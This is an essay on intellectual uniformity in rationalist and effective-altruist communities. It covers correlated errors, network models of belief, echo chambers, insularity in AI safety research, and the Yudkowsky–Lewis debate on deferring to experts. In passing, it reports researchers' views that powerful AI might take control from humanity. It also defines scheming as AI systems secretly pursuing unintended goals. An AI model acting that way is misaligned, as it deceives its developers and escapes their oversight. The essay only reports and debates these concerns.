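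The two men also disagreed about method. Hanson extrapolated from past patterns. He found that economic growth had been fairly steady except for a few sudden jumps, which came with the modern human brain, farming and industry, and he used their size and timing to predict another. Yudkowsky deduced what should happen from how intelligence and self-improvement work, even if it had no precedent. Haggstrom thought Hanson had too few data points, and worried that Yudkowsky's defence of unprecedented predictions resembled the crank's argument that people laughed at Galileo too. Much of the argument in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book was about method, as in Hanson's chapter "Abstraction, Not Analogy" and Yudkowsky's reply, "Whence Your Abstractions?"

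Their dispute over method had limits. Both men aspired to be ideal Bayesians, and both knew the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that two such reasoners who start with the same prior can't knowingly go on disagreeing about a probability. They took their continuing disagreement as a sign that at least one of them was being irrational, which bothered Yudkowsky in particular. Haggstrom doubted that this conclusion follows, because nobody has shown which prior is correct. Neither debater seems to have considered that treating the future of AI as a matter of probabilities might itself be the problem.

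Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, disagrees with Yudkowsky in a sharper tone. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he listed 19 points of agreement and more than 20 of disagreement. He agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, that such systems might arrive soon, and that no existing plan for aligning them was likely to work without a lot of revision.

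Members of the community disagree about some of Yudkowsky's most important claims. Christiano expected AI systems to gradually get better at improving themselves, and to become very useful for alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous. He thought researchers could learn a lot from experiments and failures along the way, even if they had only one chance to get the final system right. He also thought breeding animals was a better analogy for training AI than natural selection, since people can deliberately shape the training. He wrote that a species bred for friendliness would probably turn out friendly, at least up to a point.

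Christiano criticised Yudkowsky's reasoning as well as his conclusions. He called some of it too sloppy to support several steps of inference, and some of the resulting claims "wildly overconfident". He thought Yudkowsky's statements about how research makes progress had no grounding in the history of science, knowledge of working academic fields or research experience. As evidence, he cited Yudkowsky's incorrect prediction that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson.

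This is strong evidence against the idea that rationalists defer to their founder. It is weaker evidence that they differ in method, because Christiano mostly held Yudkowsky to standards they share. He wanted concrete predictions, less certainty and closer attention to the best opposing arguments, and he wondered whether Yudkowsky should have lost "Bayes points" over the progress of language models. The demand for research experience is partly an exception, since it gives weight to knowledge gained from practice rather than argument. An outsider who doubts that AI could ever take over would still see two people who agree that it could.

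Surveys of LessWrong users show wider disagreement about politics. *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics* points out that Slate Star Codex's readers included the conservative columnist Ross Douthat and the liberal Ezra Klein. That only shows that the blog appealed to them, and they may never have written anything for the community. Even among committed members, a libertarian and a social democrat can disagree about taxes while both expect the answer to come from economic studies and a cost-benefit estimate.

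These disagreements show that rationalists do not all think the same things. They also extend beyond conclusions to method, since whether to rely on trends or mechanisms is a serious methodological question. But they do not refute Weyl's more careful complaint that rationalists are open to many ideas within one dominant way of reasoning. People who come to doubt that way of reasoning may also stop calling themselves rationalists, as some "post-rationalists" seem to have done. This would make the remaining community look more united than the people who have passed through it.

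### Cremer's argument about shared values

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had spent several years around effective altruism, gave the most detailed account of how a movement could become uniform without anyone intending it. She based it on her experience between 2015 and 2020. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Effective altruists want to do as much good as possible with each dollar and hour. People who already agree with each other waste less time debating goals and methods, so organisations prefer to hire and fund people they call "value-aligned".
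2. People who share those values often share reading, habits and other assumptions too, including some that none of them recognise as assumptions.
3. The people who choose whom to hire and fund came from the same small group and move between the organisations that give money and those that receive it. They tend to pick people who think as they do.
4. The movement admires intelligence and trusts the leaders it considers most intelligent. A member who questions something fundamental risks looking too slow to understand it. Smaller criticisms are welcome, and they reassure everyone that criticism works.
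5. People who don't fit in leave or never join. Fewer and fewer members are then likely to find an outside objection plausible enough to investigate, so mistakes in the shared assumptions survive.

Cremer didn't claim to know how often all this happens. She pointed to surveys in which 64% to 81% of effective altruists, depending on the year, favoured consequentialism, compared with 23% of professional philosophers. She allowed that effective altruists might be right about ethics, but thought that selection, shared reading or groupthink could also explain the gap. She wanted someone to measure how much agreement the movement has and how much would be useful, since a group needs something in common to work together.

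Hiring "value-aligned" people might well improve feedback if the term means wanting to do good and caring about evidence, because people who care whether a plan works have a reason to say when it doesn't. Cremer's argument applies when organisations also expect new people to share their priorities, favourite thinkers and style of reasoning. She found no clear public definition of the term, so it is hard to know which meaning organisations use when hiring.

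Brennan gave the fullest reply to Cremer's case, but was responding to *Doing EA Better*, which had repeated and extended it. Brennan agreed that effective altruism should be more intellectually diverse and should consult more subject-matter experts, but argued that every movement has a shared ideology, and that a feminist organisation isn't at fault for declining to hire someone who likes traditional gender roles. In Brennan's view, funders naturally support work they agree with, partly because good work tends to persuade them. Brennan also suspected that people who call for more political diversity mostly want more leftists, and wouldn't welcome a campaigner against "wokeness".

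This argument is convincing for movements that exist to promote a cause, but less so for one that presents itself as an open search for the best way to do good. Cremer had said in reply to a comment that she didn't think these tendencies were abnormal, only bad for a group with such large ambitions.

Brennan also argued that some of the shared beliefs are true, such as atheism and the belief that factory farming is cruel. A group shouldn't recruit people who are wrong just for variety. But members' confidence in a belief doesn't rule out that selection produced that confidence.

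Effective altruists have treated critics better than Cremer's model would predict. She and Luke Kemp, who had written a critical paper together, feared for their careers. Three of the movement's most prominent funders then publicly promised not to hold the criticism against them, and the philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, asked for proposals for more such work. Brennan doubted that many other movements would do the same. But public promises to two well-known critics don't show what happens to an unknown applicant, and *Doing EA Better* complained that funding and platforms still went to a narrow range of people.

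Only part of Cremer's argument applies to rationalists. Most people who read Astral Codex Ten or comment on LessWrong don't depend on the community for a salary or a grant, so nobody can select them through hiring or funding. The argument fits the organisations much better because, as Brennan notes, MIRI, Redwood Research and Anthropic all hire researchers who will follow their research agendas. The part about status may apply more widely, since Cremer listed Yudkowsky, Alexander and Hanson among the people effective altruists revere.

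### Who joins, who does well and who leaves

Selection of members begins before anyone posts on LessWrong. The site's guide for new users recommends it to people who are nerdy, like putting numbers on uncertainty and don't mind reading a lot. Another introduction on the site warns newcomers that they will probably be "pretty lost" without the background it provides. This candor probably spares people some embarrassment, but people who dislike that style also learn early on to go elsewhere.

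Members who stay earn karma, which is points that other users give to their posts and comments. On LessWrong, people with more karma have stronger votes, so writers whom existing members like have the most influence over what everyone sees. The forum limits this effect by letting readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment and whether they want to see more like it.

It is hard to tell whether posts earn karma mainly for good arguments or for familiar ones. Brooks and others used language models to grade a quarter of the posts published on the EA Forum since 2024, and posts with higher grades tended to have more karma. But one of the grading criteria was how well a post suited its readers' way of thinking, and language models may also give higher grades to the kinds of arguments forum users already like.

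Departures can make a group more uniform even if nobody in it changes their mind. In a hypothetical group of 100 people evenly split on some question, suppose 5% of one side and 15% of the other leave each year, perhaps because the second side finds the discussions more tiring. If nobody joins, about 40 people would remain after ten years, and 75% of them would be on the same side. A survey of those people would look the same as if the group had persuaded its dissenters. Cremer reported that people who read her essay before publication knew of others who had left effective altruism, or never dared to join, for the reasons she described, but nobody has counted how many.

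Some people stay away from rationalist communities because of a dispute about race. Hereditarians hold that genes explain part of the average difference in IQ scores between racial groups. Critics say that tolerating this view lends respectability to racism and makes the people it concerns unwelcome. Those who defend tolerating it say that a community seeking the truth shouldn't rule out claims in advance, and that listening to a view doesn't mean endorsing it.

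The dispute became public in 2021, when The New York Times profiled Alexander. Quillette's *Scott Alexander, Philosopher King of the Weird People* (2021) accused the newspaper of insinuating, without evidence, that his blog was connected to ethnonationalism. In *A grand anticlimax*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2021) took the profile's thesis to be that rationalism leads people to dangerous beliefs. He agreed that some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things, but judged the benefit worth the risk.

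Effective altruists had a similar argument in 2023 over an old email about race by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his apology for it. *Doing EA Better* lists this episode among the events that left many members disillusioned. Brennan thinks there are racists in effective altruism because its members don't like to end friendships over beliefs, and accepts that one could argue this tolerance has gone too far. The same tolerance helps critics like Cremer keep their friends in the movement, so it probably makes the community more varied in some ways and less in others.

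## When thinking alike harms a group's judgement

Uniformity is a fault in a community only if it makes the community's judgements worse, which happens mainly when people make the same mistakes. If a hundred people separately guess the population of a city, some guess too high and others too low, so their average is usually more accurate than most of the individual guesses. But if they all learned the figure from the same outdated atlas, averaging their guesses won't correct the error.

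### What a hundred similar judges are worth

Suppose that n judges estimate some quantity, and that each judge's error averages zero and has variance s² (the average of the squared error). The errors of any two judges have correlation r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. The group's error is the sum of the individual errors divided by n. To find its variance, add s² for each of the n judges and rs² for each of the n(n − 1) ways of matching one judge with another, then divide by n²:

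error variance of the average = (ns² + n(n − 1)rs²) / n² = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If the errors are unrelated, averaging 100 judges cuts the variance to a hundredth of s². If r is 0.3, it only cuts the variance to 0.307s². Since 1/0.307 is about 3.3, the hundred judges are worth about three independent ones. More judges of the same kind would barely help, because the variance can't fall below 0.3s².

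One outsider whose errors are unrelated to the group's would help more than any number of new members. If the outsider is as accurate as a typical member and the group gives the outsider's estimate a weight of about 23%, the variance falls to about 0.235s². If the outsider's errors are typically twice as large as a member's, a weight of about 7% still reduces the variance to 0.285s². So a group can have good reason to listen to people who are less reliable than its members.

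Nobody has measured r for rationalists, and 0.3 is only an illustration. r is also the correlation between people's errors, not between their opinions. Nearly all LessWrong respondents think humans are warming the climate, and this agreement does no harm because they are right. Shared training can improve a group's judgement even while making its members think more alike. If a course halved each judge's variance but raised r to 0.5, the variance of the average would fall from 0.307s² to about 0.25s². A defender of the Sequences could argue that they have this kind of effect.

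Trained scientists make shared errors too. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes research on published claims about how drugs affect genes. The researchers treated the scientists who had written about each claim as a community. Claims from centralised communities were much less likely to replicate, because the experiments behind them were not independent.

### Agreement that adds no evidence

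Agreement within a group is weak evidence if people joined because they agreed. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen imagines someone who believes the Paleo diet is best and chooses whom to trust based on whether they believe it too. Their agreement should then count for very little, even if each reached the belief independently, because they were chosen for agreeing. LessWrong formed around the Sequences, so the fact that many of its users think the Sequences are largely right is poor evidence that they are.

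Nguyen does not discount all agreement of this kind. Most scientists who accept climate change have never analysed the data and trust the specialists, but their agreement is still some evidence because they have good reasons for whom they trust.

People can also go wrong together without anyone reasoning badly. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of research on how beliefs spread, Kevin Zollman (2025) gives the example of people guessing whether a bag holds more red or blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles, then announces a guess. You are fourth in line and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said red. The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, so that draw and yours together contain at least as many reds as blues. The other two announcements add slightly more evidence for red, so you say red, and everyone after you does the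 same. The whole group can be wrong even if all the marbles they drew, combined, pointed to the right answer.

This is awkward for rationalists, who mainly aim to improve individual reasoning. Everyone in the example reasons perfectly, but the group still fails because people share their conclusions and not their evidence. The rationalist habit of giving probabilities helps a little, since "55% red" reveals more than "red". It helps less if people have already adjusted their number towards one from Yudkowsky or Alexander. Zollman cites two experiments in which group estimates leaned towards the initial guesses of the best-connected people.

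### Can a group communicate too quickly?

Zollman (2007) used simulations to argue that scientists are sometimes more reliable as a group when they know less about each other's results. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with doctors choosing between two drugs:

1. The old drug is known to work 50% of the time. The new one actually works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors think its rate could be either 50.1% or 49.9%.
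2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better, and gives whichever drug they prefer to 1,000 patients.
3. The doctors see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, and choose again.
4. If every doctor comes to prefer the old drug, nobody tests the new one any more and the mistake becomes permanent.

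When all the doctors see each other's results, one unlucky run can put everyone off the new drug. In a ring, where each doctor hears only from the doctors on either side, the effect of an unlucky run spreads slowly. Someone further round is probably still using the new drug and can eventually win the others back. Doctors in a ring are more accurate but take longer to agree.

Rosenstock and colleagues varied the numbers and found that the advantage often disappears. With ten doctors, it was under two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and zero when it worked 52.5% of the time or more. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the fully connected group was right in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. Slow communication helps only when there are few researchers, little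 data and hardly any difference between the theories. Even then, Rosenstock's team thought it was better to share all the data and have some stubborn researchers keep testing the less promising theory.

In a 2010 passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman warned that combining the two remedies, limited information and extreme starting opinions, makes disagreement last too long and gives worse results than either alone. A community that is both isolated and very confident should worry about this.

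Predicting the future of AI looks more like the hard version of the problem than the easy one. For years few people studied AI's risks, they had little data, and the theories were difficult to tell apart. Rationalists also communicate quickly, since anyone can read a popular LessWrong post the day it appears. So early agreement about AI is riskier than early agreement about a question that a large trial could settle. But these models match real communities loosely, so they can only suggest that rationalists might have settled on a view too early.

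### Diversity against ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page went further in 2004 and claimed that a varied group of problem solvers can beat a group of the individually best ones. In their model, each person looks for better solutions by a fixed method until it finds no improvement, and then another person continues from there. The best individuals tend to have similar methods and get stuck in the same places, while a randomly chosen group has more ways to continue.

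Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked in 2014 as close to trivial. Its assumptions more or less guarantee its conclusion. Hong and Page assumed that nobody always finds the best solution, but that whenever one person gets stuck short of it, someone else in the population can improve on their answer. A large enough random group will then include everyone it needs. They also assumed a population so large that the group of the "best" consists entirely of copies of the single best person, who all get stuck at the same points.

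Thompson's objection means that nobody can cite the theorem as proof that a varied committee will outperform a talented one. It leaves the modest point that a group of identical people, however brilliant, does no better than one of them, which is also what the correlation formula gives when r is 1. Zollman concludes from a wider set of models and experiments that variety in how people search helps with hard problems and makes little difference on easy ones. He means variety of opinion and behaviour, which he says has a complicated relationship with demographic variety. The results therefore don't show that LessWrong reasons badly because most of its survey respondents are men.

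### Bubbles and echo chambers

Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, though people often use "bubble" and "echo chamber" for the same thing. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear relevant outside voices, perhaps only because they get their news from friends who resemble them. In an echo chamber, people hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Members trust each other far more than they trust anyone else, and membership requires accepting core beliefs that justify this difference.

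Showing people what they have missed corrects a bubble, but it can strengthen an echo chamber. If a leader predicts that outsiders will call the group a cult, the leader seems wiser when they do. Evidence about what people read therefore can't rule out an echo chamber. Nguyen makes this objection to studies which found that liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites. It would apply equally to a list of all the academic papers that rationalists cite.

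Rationalists would be in a bubble if they often missed relevant outside work but changed their minds when someone showed it to them. They would be in an echo chamber if they trusted an argument less because an outsider made it, or if newcomers had to agree that academics are generally foolish or dishonest. A researcher could test for distrust of outsiders by showing LessWrong users the same argument attributed to either a well-known member or an unfamiliar professor.

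The evidence so far fits a bubble better than an echo chamber. LessWrong's guide for new users doesn't ask them to distrust anyone, and Alexander published Weyl's answer, which would be odd in an echo chamber. Even Weyl accused rationalists of ignoring only certain kinds of outsider. But a community can be in a bubble on most subjects and an echo chamber on a few. Alexander's suspicion of the disciplines on Weyl's list is at least a mild example of discrediting people in advance.

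Distrust is sometimes justified. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to think most people around them corrupt and untrustworthy. People go wrong when they distrust outsiders for being outsiders, whether or not those outsiders are reliable.

Uniformity does more harm to a group's judgement when the group also disdains outside experts. A uniform group that respects competent outsiders has a good chance of hearing about its shared mistakes. If its members look down on those outsiders and give their judgements zero weight, the variance in the earlier example stays at 0.307s². Models of distrust suggest the same. In *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), simulated researchers who discounted their neighbours' evidence took longer to reach the truth. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2019), simulated researchers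 who mistrusted evidence from people with different beliefs split into factions that disagreed about several unrelated questions at once.

### How much skill lies outside

The harm from ignoring outsiders depends on how much they know. In a post on the EA Forum and LessWrong, one member roughly estimated how many skilled professionals belong to the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The member generously guessed that the two communities had 20,000 people in total, half of them in the United States, and assumed that their professions matched those in LessWrong's 2023 survey.

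| Profession | In the communities (US) | All in the US | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineers | 5,650 | 4.4 million | 0.13% |
| Lawyers | 170 | 1.3 million | 0.01% |
| Physicists | 320 | 21,000 | 1.5% |

These figures are very rough. The first row counts everyone who works in computing as a software engineer, and the writer thought 320 physicists was probably too many. But the shares would still be tiny even if the community were several times larger. The writer had seen effective altruist projects fail for reasons that a specialist could have explained in an hour or two.

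One reader objected that the Vienna Circle, a small group, transformed philosophy in the 1920s and 1930s even though most clever people were outside it too. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a small group can't achieve much, but consulting a lawyer is still just as useful. The writer also allowed an exception for fields that the community had more or less invented, where most of the specialists might be members.

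### AI safety as a test case

AI safety was once a field of that kind. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that the overlapping groups concerned with AI risk form a single community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a student who joins a university group, reads a book about superintelligence, takes a job building language models and keeps up with safety research on the community's forums. At every step the student meets people with the same concerns, so the selection that Cremer described in effective altruism could start well before anyone applies for a job.

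Their study describes how a shared outlook sustains itself, but it does not show whether the outlook is wrong or unusually narrow. Sociologists also apply the term "epistemic culture" to physics and molecular biology, so having one is not a fault in itself.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, do make a comparison. They examined who wrote with whom on 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics, the study of present harms such as biased algorithms, at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If people had chosen their co-authors at random, the figure would have been roughly half. Safety researchers were only slightly more insular, with 73.5% of their collaborations inside their own field, compared with 68.2% for ethics researchers. (The overall figure is higher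 than both because a collaboration between the fields counts once in the total but lowers each field's own score.)

The true separation is probably smaller than measured, because Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors tend to get the same label automatically since they share papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, but this is weak evidence that the connection is fragile, because the figure was still 52.9% after the labels were shuffled at random. The data also leave out LessWrong posts, and therefore many of the people critics have in mind. Still, the separation probably hinders both fields to some extent, because they share several research problems, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*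 (2026).

Research on scheming, meaning AI systems that secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend, offers more direct evidence of possible shared errors. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, had no strong theory, and were too quick to see human traits in their animals. Summerfield and colleagues saw a risk of the same mistakes in AI research, partly because a small, tight-knit set of authors who already expected dangerous AI had written most of the papers. If they all lean towards the alarming interpretation, more papers from them won't correct it. However, Summerfield and colleagues criticised the methods without denying the danger, and their paper came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, so at least some people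 working on AI safety recognised the problem.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, reports a complaint consistent with a bubble. Some specialists in language processing say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. Transformer is an online publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so it was criticising the circle that funds it.

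The field has also become less dependent on that circle. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023 and 2024 was a record year for new organisations. More funders should mean more varied views, unless they all hire from the same training programmes.

### What shared assumptions are good for

People who agree on the basics can work faster. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that he had to vet strangers, but "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Speed is worth some loss of accuracy if powerful AI is coming soon. But outside scrutiny would test the belief that it is coming soon, so the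 community can't rely on that belief alone to justify doing without scrutiny.

A close community can also keep working on an unpopular idea until there is enough evidence to judge it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment work as "very fringe". Someone who first had to convince a typical computer science department might well have given up, but rationalists gave AI risk their attention early. They were like the doctors on the far side of the ring in Zollman's model, who keep testing a drug that everyone else has abandoned. So a group whose members think alike can still make the world's research more varied.

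The rest of the world benefits from the group's work only if the group shares its results and hears criticism from outsiders. When Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, a common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

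## When an outsider may reasonably overrule experts

Rationalists have argued with each other about how to tell whether someone who rejects a profession's view is right, arrogant, or both. In November 2017 Yudkowsky published a short book on when a non-specialist can know better than the specialists. Around the same time Gregory Lewis, a doctor who was researching catastrophic biological risks, argued on the EA Forum that rationalists and effective altruists should hardly ever trust their own judgement over that of experts.

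### Yudkowsky's theory of institutional failure

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky starts from financial markets. He explains in the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), that he would accept the market's price for a large company's shares even if he thought he saw a mistake in it. Thousands of well-paid people look for such mistakes, and anyone who finds one can make money by trading on it, which also corrects the price. His argument for sometimes trusting yourself over an institution is that most institutions don't work like this. It has five steps:

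1. People can be relied on to fix a mistake only if someone who sees it has the power to fix it and gains by doing so.
2. In many institutions nobody is in that position.
3. Mistakes can therefore last for years in those institutions, even if many intelligent people know about them.
4. An outsider can sometimes recognise such an institution, and can follow the arguments well enough to see that it is making a mistake.
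5. In those cases, the outsider may reasonably trust their own judgement over the official view.

Yudkowsky groups the failures in the second step under three headings:

- **The people who decide do not bear the costs.** In his main example, Japan's central bankers earned no bonus if the economy grew.
- **Some people know things that others can't verify.** The owner of a sound used car can't prove that it is sound, because the owner of a bad one would say the same, so buyers offer less for both. Someone who has discovered a real medical scandal has a similar problem, since so many other people are also demanding attention.
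- **Everyone is stuck in a bad equilibrium**, a situation in which nobody gains by changing unless others change too. A scientist who used better but unfamiliar statistics might not get into the leading journals, and universities hire people who publish in those journals.

Yudkowsky's most detailed example is intravenous food for babies who can't digest milk. For decades its fat came from soybean oil, which can damage the liver. He quotes figures from a popular health book showing that, among babies whose livers were already damaged, 37% of those who stayed on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 9% of those given fish oil. For years only one American hospital, in Boston, could provide the safer version, and selling it across state lines was illegal. He blames several failures, including that researchers get little credit for the large confirming studies that would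 settle such a question, and that few members of the public could follow the chemistry well enough to be angry about it.

This example supports the first three steps better than the fourth. Specialists in Boston developed the safer formula, and Yudkowsky read about it afterwards. He sided with some experts against a system that had failed to act on what they knew, which is much easier than discovering the problem himself.

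The theory is more precise than a general distrust of institutions. For example, Yudkowsky thinks that houses are often overpriced but rarely underpriced. Investors can't easily bet against a single house, so nothing stops optimistic buyers from pushing its price too high. But if a house were obviously cheap, somebody would buy it. So a buyer has good reason to question a high price but little reason to expect a bargain.

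### Yudkowsky's warnings

Yudkowsky warned readers against finding this kind of failure everywhere. He wrote that a careless cynic can always think of some bad incentive, and so will conclude that any institution is broken. His example was dismissing what physicists say about the Higgs boson because academia is broken, a mistake he nearly made himself when he bet against the particle's discovery.

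He also thought people should check their explanations of failure against the facts. For example, some parents drove for hours every month to buy the safer formula in Boston, which is strong evidence against the idea that hospitals kept using the harmful one because parents don't care about newborn babies.

He gave modest estimates of how often people can expect to do better than the experts. He thought most people could substantially improve on their civilisation's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, and only after years of work. About once a year, they might combine existing unorthodox ideas into something that works better for them than the standard advice. They could pick a side in a dispute between experts much more often. He compared this to guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race, which is far easier than winning it.

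A rationalist who followed this advice would rarely claim to know better than a whole profession. But people have to judge for themselves whether they are following it, and someone who sees failure everywhere is unlikely to notice that they aren't.

### Lewis's case for deferring

Lewis's argument starts with two people, Adam and Beatrice, looking at a tree. They are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other all their reasons, but Adam is 80% sure it is an oak and Beatrice only 40%.

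1. A bystander who knows only this has no reason to favour either of them, and should say 60%.
2. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so they should say 60% too. If Adam stays closer to 80% because his reasons still seem good to him, he counts them twice, since his 80% already included them.
3. The same applies to larger groups. Your own opinion should count for no more than that of any other equally reliable person.
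4. Experts are more reliable than amateurs, because they have more evidence and have thought about it for longer.
5. So on almost any question that experts have studied, an amateur should adopt their consensus, or be very unsure if they have none.

Lewis compared an amateur's judgement to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who can read the clock learns nothing more about the time from the sundial.

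The third step depends on how closely people's errors are related. Lewis noted that averaging a hundred guesses makes the typical error ten times smaller, but this is true only if the errors are unrelated. If experts tend to make the same mistakes, an equally accurate outsider who doesn't share them deserves far more weight than the roughly 1% that Lewis's rule would give one voice among 101. But even the 23% weight in the earlier example of a hundred similar judges isn't enough to overrule the experts, and few amateurs are as accurate as a specialist.

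Lewis expected people to reply that experts are biased or have bad incentives, so he asked what makes the amateur better. Economists' poor predictions are a reason to trust an amateur only if the amateur predicts better. If ideology distorts economics, it probably distorts amateur economics too. A drug company wants evidence that its product works whether or not it does, but such evidence is easier to get if the drug does work, so even a badly motivated expert may be more reliable than a well-motivated amateur. And if a whole profession really is hopeless, other well-informed people may have studied the question and still disagree with the amateur.

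Lewis gives the example of a student who learns in an introductory economics course that a minimum wage makes employers dismiss workers, and thinks this settles the matter. He cited a poll of 38 leading economists who were split on whether a minimum wage puts low-skilled workers out of work, and who leaned towards supporting it overall. These economists all know the introductory argument, so they probably also know something the student doesn't.

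### Who decides whom to defer to?

Yudkowsky objected that nobody defers consistently. When someone recommended giving every person's opinion equal weight, he asked why they didn't believe in God, since most people do. The person replied, "Just no." Yudkowsky concluded that everyone trusts their own reasoning at some point, if only to decide whose opinions count.

Lewis tried to apply his rule even to the existence of God. His own reasoning led him to atheism, but he put the probability that God exists at about 10%. He mostly discounted the number of believers, because people don't form religious beliefs independently, and he lowered his estimate because better-informed people tend to be atheists. He didn't go much lower because some very capable thinkers are religious. This is more consistent than saying "just no", but each adjustment relies on Lewis's own judgement. He also conceded that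 few philosophers accept modesty as strong as his, so anyone who followed his rule would have to doubt the rule itself. He made an exception for the rule and admitted that this was inelegant.

Yudkowsky also objected to the claim, made by defenders of modesty, that a rationalist's belief that he reasons unusually well is worth nothing because cranks believe the same of themselves. He replied that dreamers often think they are awake, but this gives someone who is awake no reason to think there is a one-in-three chance that he is asleep, because he has evidence that dreamers lack. He argued that someone who has studied common errors of reasoning and practised avoiding them should likewise take that into account.

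That is sound as a point about probability, but it doesn't show that practising rationality makes people better judges of economics or medicine. To find out, we would need a record of their judgements.

### Two claims and some arithmetic

In a discussion of his essay, Lewis reduced Yudkowsky's position to two claims. The first is that on a fair number of subjects, the supposed experts pursue the truth so poorly that a sensible rationalist could do better. The second is that rationalists can reliably tell which subjects these are. He thought betting against experts was justified only if both claims were true, and that the community's record did not support them.

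A calculation shows why the second claim matters so much. Suppose experts are wrong on 10% of questions, and an outsider who is quite good at spotting errors reviews 1,000 of their views. The outsider flags 80% of the wrong views but only 20% of the correct ones, which comes to 80 of the 100 wrong views and 180 of the 900 correct ones. Only 80 of the 260 flagged views, or about 31%, are wrong, so an outsider who overruled the experts at every flag would be mistaken more than two-thirds of the time.

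Bayes's rule gives the same result. The odds that the experts are wrong start at 1 to 9. The outsider is four times as likely to flag a wrong view as a correct one (80% against 20%), so a flag raises the odds to 4 to 9. For a flag to make the experts more likely wrong than right, it must be more than nine times as likely when they are wrong as when they are right. An outsider who catches 80% of errors would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 9% of correct views.

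| Experts wrong | Errors flagged | Correct views flagged | Share of flagged views that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| 30% | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The third row describes the person Yudkowsky warned about, who sees failure everywhere. This person catches most of the experts' errors, but their objections carry no information because they are just as likely to object to correct views. The fourth row shows what Yudkowsky's theory could achieve. If it can identify fields in which experts are wrong 30% of the time, even an outsider with a fairly high rate of false alarms will usually be right when they object.

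All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for rationalists or anyone else. The false-alarm rate is particularly hard to learn, because people seldom find out that their ideas were bad. A reader of *Inadequacy and Modesty* imagined someone who proposes 50 government policies, of which ten are adopted and eight work. That success rate could overstate the person's judgment, because governments tend to adopt the most respectable proposals, and experts might see at once that 30 of the other 40 were terrible. Another reader replied that the outsider should show experts all 50 and drop the ones they can explain are terrible, which would lower the false-alarm rate.

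An outsider can also be right that the experts are wrong and still propose a wrong alternative. In the second row, 64% of the flagged views are wrong. If the outsider has the right replacement in three-quarters of those cases, the outsider is right 48% of the time, compared with 36% for the experts, but is still wrong slightly more often than right.

However, trying an idea that is probably wrong can make sense if it costs little. When a standard light box didn't help his wife's severe winter depression, Yudkowsky spent about $600 on far more light, from 130 bulbs, and reported that the worst symptoms went away. He could find no published study of this, but even a small chance of success would have justified the cost, so he didn't need to believe he knew more than psychiatrists. By contrast, a parent who refused a proven cancer treatment for a child would need to be very sure they knew more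 than oncologists.

### Shulman's middle position

Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the same discussion, thought that Yudkowsky overestimated how often institutions are dysfunctional and should check more carefully for good reasons behind what they do. But he didn't accept Lewis's rule either. In his view, you often can't tell who is the better judge of a question without learning a good deal about the question itself.

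His advice was to find out why specialists disagree before taking a side. If many physicists hold one view and many others hold a conflicting one, there are probably good arguments for both. Someone who heard the arguments for one view first should find out what its opponents say, and whether they know something that is hard for outsiders to understand.

Shulman thought Yudkowsky had done this for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Physicists who study the question mostly know each other's arguments, which are public, and don't claim to have hidden ones. Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because many rival interpretations either amount to many-worlds under another name or leave open whether it is true. Shulman had seen nothing like the same diligence from Yudkowsky on nutrition or on the role of precedent in law.

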